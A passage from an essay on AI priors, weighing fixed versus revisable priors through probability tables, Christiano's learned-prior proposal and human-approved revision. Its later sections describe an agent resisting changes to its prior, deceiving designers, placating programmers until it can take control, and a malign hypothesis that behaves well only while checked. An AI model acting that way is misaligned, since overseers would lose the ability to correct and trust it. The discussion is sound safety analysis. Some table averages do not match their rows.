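The premise that little is lost is weaker still, because something might corrupt the revision process. In the next table, there is a 10% chance that this happens and leaves the designers with nothing. Otherwise, there is a 50% chance that correct standards exist and, if they do, a 50% chance that the agent finds them.

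| What happens if the agent may revise | Probability | Value with revision | Value with the fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something corrupts the process | 10% | 0 | 60 |
| Correct standards exist and the agent finds them | 22.5% | 100 | 60 |
| Correct standards exist but the agent misses them | 22.5% | 59 | 60 |
| There are no correct standards | 45% | 59 | 60 |
| Average | | 62.3 | 60 |

Revision is still slightly better. If the chance of corruption rises above about 13%, fixing the prior becomes better, and at 20% revision is worth only 55.4. More generally, let F be the value of the fixed prior and R the average value of revision when nothing corrupts it. If corruption leaves nothing, revision is worthwhile when

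chance of corruption < 1 − F/R

A designer who thinks the starting prior is poor might put F at 20 and R at 50, and should accept any risk of corruption below 60%. With F at 90 and R at 93, the limit is about 3%. So the case for revision is strongest when designers have the least confidence in the prior. They need to use their own credences for this comparison, because an immodest agent would favour the prior it already has.

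Revision can also do harm when nobody interferes with it. Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that reflection is path-dependent, since what a person reads first affects how they interpret everything they read later. The comment is about ethics, but the same could happen to a prior. Suppose an agent goes through 100 rounds of reflection, and in each round the odds between two hypotheses either double or halve, depending on which argument it happens to meet first. The odds will typically end up about ten doublings, or a factor of a thousand, from where they started. If there are no correct standards, nothing pulls them back. After each round, the agent also favors its new prior, because it uses that prior to judge.

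Designers who cared about the original odds would count this drift as a loss. If they value revision at 30 instead of 59 in the case with no correct standards, its average value in the table falls to 49.3, well below the 60 for the fixed prior. People can care a great deal about questions that have no correct answer, but the wager depended on nobody minding which prior the agent ends up with when none is correct.

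### If a prior only expresses someone's standards

On the view that a prior expresses how much an agent cares about each possible universe, an agent that revises its prior changes what it cares about and discovers nothing. The wager then gives no reason for revision, because there are no correct standards to find. This seems to favour fixing the prior, but the designers still have to decide whose standards it should express.

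Suppose two people share an agent that closes a restaurant when its credence that the kitchen is careless reaches 40%. One person's prior is 10% and the other's is 50%. If the agent weights them equally, it starts at 30% and leaves the restaurant open. If the second person's prior gets at least three quarters of the weight, the agent closes the restaurant before any tests. Test results will eventually settle whether the kitchen is careless, but they can't settle a disagreement about what a lever does if the agent refuses to pull it. In that case, the initial weights matter permanently.

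On this view, there is no right answer for an AI to find, so people would have to agree on how to combine their standards before handing the choice to something more capable than themselves. A 2026 interview with Dai by the research organisation Forethought covers whether a good future requires people to converge in philosophy or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. If priors only express standards, people would have to rely mostly on institutions, since argument alone might never lead them to agree.

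Even on this view, a person may not want the agent to keep today's standards forever. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, who doesn't believe in objective moral truth, considers their true values to be those they would reach through a process of reflection they endorse. Another suggested that humanity might commit to its 2026 values in case an ideology takes over later. The same commenter pointed out that earlier civilisations could have used this reasoning to lock in wives' obedience to their husbands. Similarly, someone who admired the universal prior in 1964 might have regretted building an agent that could never revise it in response to later objections.

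This makes it important to tell an endorsed change from a manipulated one. A participant in the same discussion thought that values can develop legitimately in several ways, but not through some routes, such as joining a cult. A designer who agrees needs a rule for recognising illegitimate changes of prior, and that rule will also reflect someone's standards.

Training AIs with different "epistemic constitutions" and seeing whether they converge might provide some evidence about whether correct standards exist. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, and Fin Moorhouse considered this experiment in a September 2026 conversation on Forethought's podcast. If systems that started with very different rules of reasoning came to agree, this would be some reason to think that their conclusions didn't depend on those rules. The evidence would be weak if they had all learned from the same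 human writing. Their trainers might also have discarded conclusions that struck people as weird, in which case the agreement would come from that filtering. Moorhouse doubted that having AIs repeatedly evaluate themselves would work as well as such schemes need.

### What stays fixed in each design

A program that revises its prior needs a procedure for doing so, and that procedure may itself be fixed. *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (Dai, 2013) describes three ways for designers to deal with unsolved philosophical problems, which can include the choice of prior. They can solve the problems themselves and program in the answers, which Dai calls normative AI. They can have the AI consult the minds of human philosophers as a black box, without understanding how philosophy works. Or they can understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm. Dai calls this the white-box approach,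 and he calls the understanding it requires metaphilosophy.

| Design | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Normative AI | Credences, by conditioning | The designers' prior |
| Black-box | The prior | The choice of philosophers and the way the AI consults them |
| White-box | The prior | The algorithm for doing philosophy |
| Christiano's learned prior | A text of background claims | People's judgements of plausibility and the rule for scoring texts |
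| Human-approved revision | The prior | The approval procedure |

The white-box approach is the least exposed to later human error, but it requires the most understanding in advance. If the algorithm contains a mistake, the agent may repeat it every time it revises its prior. The last two designs in the table need less theory because people remain involved.

### Learning a prior from human judgement

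Christiano's proposal begins with the claim that hypotheses in a universal prior can explain data in two ways. They can describe the world directly, or they can describe a better prior and use that to predict the world, much as short programs in Xu's clumsy language switch to Python. Christiano thinks indirect explanations will tend to dominate on realistic data, because random programs make a poor prior. An intelligent reasoner could improve on it just by thinking, for example by setting aside every hypothesis that fails to explain why the reasoner exists.

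The leading hypothesis might therefore be a malign one that predicts well only while people check it. Or it might answer simple questions well but generalise badly to the harder ones people care about. Christiano says it is unclear how serious these dangers are in practice, but he considers them huge obstacles for the theory.

He had looked for ways to work around a bad prior but came to prefer replacing it. He wants the new prior to be good enough that no program inside the system can learn one that predictably does better, judged by the beliefs people would endorse. Nobody can write those beliefs down in full, and he doesn't expect a neural network to reproduce them exactly, only to do as well as its limits allow.

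In 2020 he outlined a method for learning such a prior. In ordinary training, a network learns from labelled examples, and its implicit prior then determines how it treats unfamiliar cases. Christiano would insert human judgement between the examples and the new cases. A computer searches for a text Z, containing background claims and rules of thumb, that maximises

log P_H(Z) + Σ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

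where P_H(Z) is how plausible people find the text before they see the data. The other term measures how well people who relied on the text would predict each known answer yᵢ from its question xᵢ. People then use the best text to answer a sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate their answers.

Suppose the food inspector has records only from June, July and August and wants forecasts for the winter. One text attributes infections to warm kitchens. Another attributes them to months with a "u" in their names, which fits all three summer months but also predicts infections in January and February. If the text about the letter "u" fits the records 3 bits better but people consider it 20 bits less plausible, the text about warm kitchens scores 17 bits better overall, so the network doesn't have to determine which pattern will continue into winter.

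This approach avoids writing down a complete human prior, because the search needs only people's judgements of particular texts. But a text that covers everything relevant could be far too long for anyone to read, so Christiano would have AI systems help people assess it. Those systems have priors too, so their help could reintroduce a bad one. The search also favours texts that seem plausible, so a persuasive falsehood that fits the data can score as well as the truth.

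In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argues that flattery, plausible-sounding philosophy and hero worship easily mislead people, and that people overrate their own philosophical competence. He concludes that humans can't yet safely oversee powerful AIs. If he is right, a method that makes human judgement the permanent standard will also preserve these weaknesses.

### Approving one revision at a time

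Bostrom's list includes human review of an AI's plans, and designers could apply the same review to its prior. The agent would start with an approved prior. When the agent or anyone else proposed a replacement, a team would compare the two, focusing on situations in which they lead to different actions. If the team approved the change, it would store the old prior and a complete record of the agent's observations. The agent's credences depend only on its prior and this record, so the team could later restore its old beliefs exactly.

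Being able to reverse a change makes revision less risky. In the wager's table, the designers could accept a 13% chance of corruption if it left them with nothing, but about 32% if they could catch the problem and recover an outcome worth 40. Reversing the change wouldn't undo what the agent had already done, so a new prior should control only minor decisions at first. But this caution has the same drawback as forced practice, because a prior may work well for minor decisions and badly for the ones that nobody dares to test.

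The chance that reviewers approve a bad prior also grows with the number of revisions. If one proposal in ten is bad and the reviewers miss a tenth of the bad ones, each proposal has a 1% chance of being bad and getting approved. After 50 proposals, there is a 39% chance that they have approved at least one bad prior. That risk would be tolerable if they could always reverse the mistake, but a bad prior might lead the agent to interfere with the review.

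Even an agent with a good prior has a reason to interfere with attempts to change it, because an agent that judges priors by its own will favor its own. Its designers therefore can't rely on it to consent to a change or to describe the alternatives accurately. Soares and Fallenstein say that punishing an agent for trying to take control would only encourage it to placate its programmers until it could win. They add that people can't safely ask such an agent to design a solution, because it would have an incentive to deceive them about that too.

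People could respond by taking much longer over each decision. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a Long Reflection, a period in which humanity would examine its values and options before doing anything irreversible. Dai's alternative, the Long Self-Correction, emphasizes fixing people's flaws more than giving them time. In the comments on Dai's post, Ord said he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He was wary of formal procedures because they might make the process more likely to get stuck. Dai worried that human flaws could send it off course early, or that overconfident people might end it too soon.

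Slow review may be acceptable. Bostrom argues that the universe contains so many resources that humanity can tolerate some waste and some unnecessary constraints. One objection is that this depends on what people value. If twice the resources would allow twice as many good lives, and each life counts equally, then wasting half the resources is a very large loss. Review also requires enough reviewers. A team might examine every change to one agent's prior, but it couldn't keep up with trillions of agents that each thought faster than a person.

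In a conversation for Forethought, Adelstein and Moorhouse considered whether people should always be able to take back control from AIs or should at some point "tie ourselves to the mast". Reviewers who keep the power to reverse changes to a prior might undo a good revision because its conclusions seem strange to them. If they give up that power and allow no more revisions, the last prior they approved becomes fixed, along with any errors they missed. If they instead let the agent continue alone, its revision procedure replaces their judgment as the part that nobody outside can correct.
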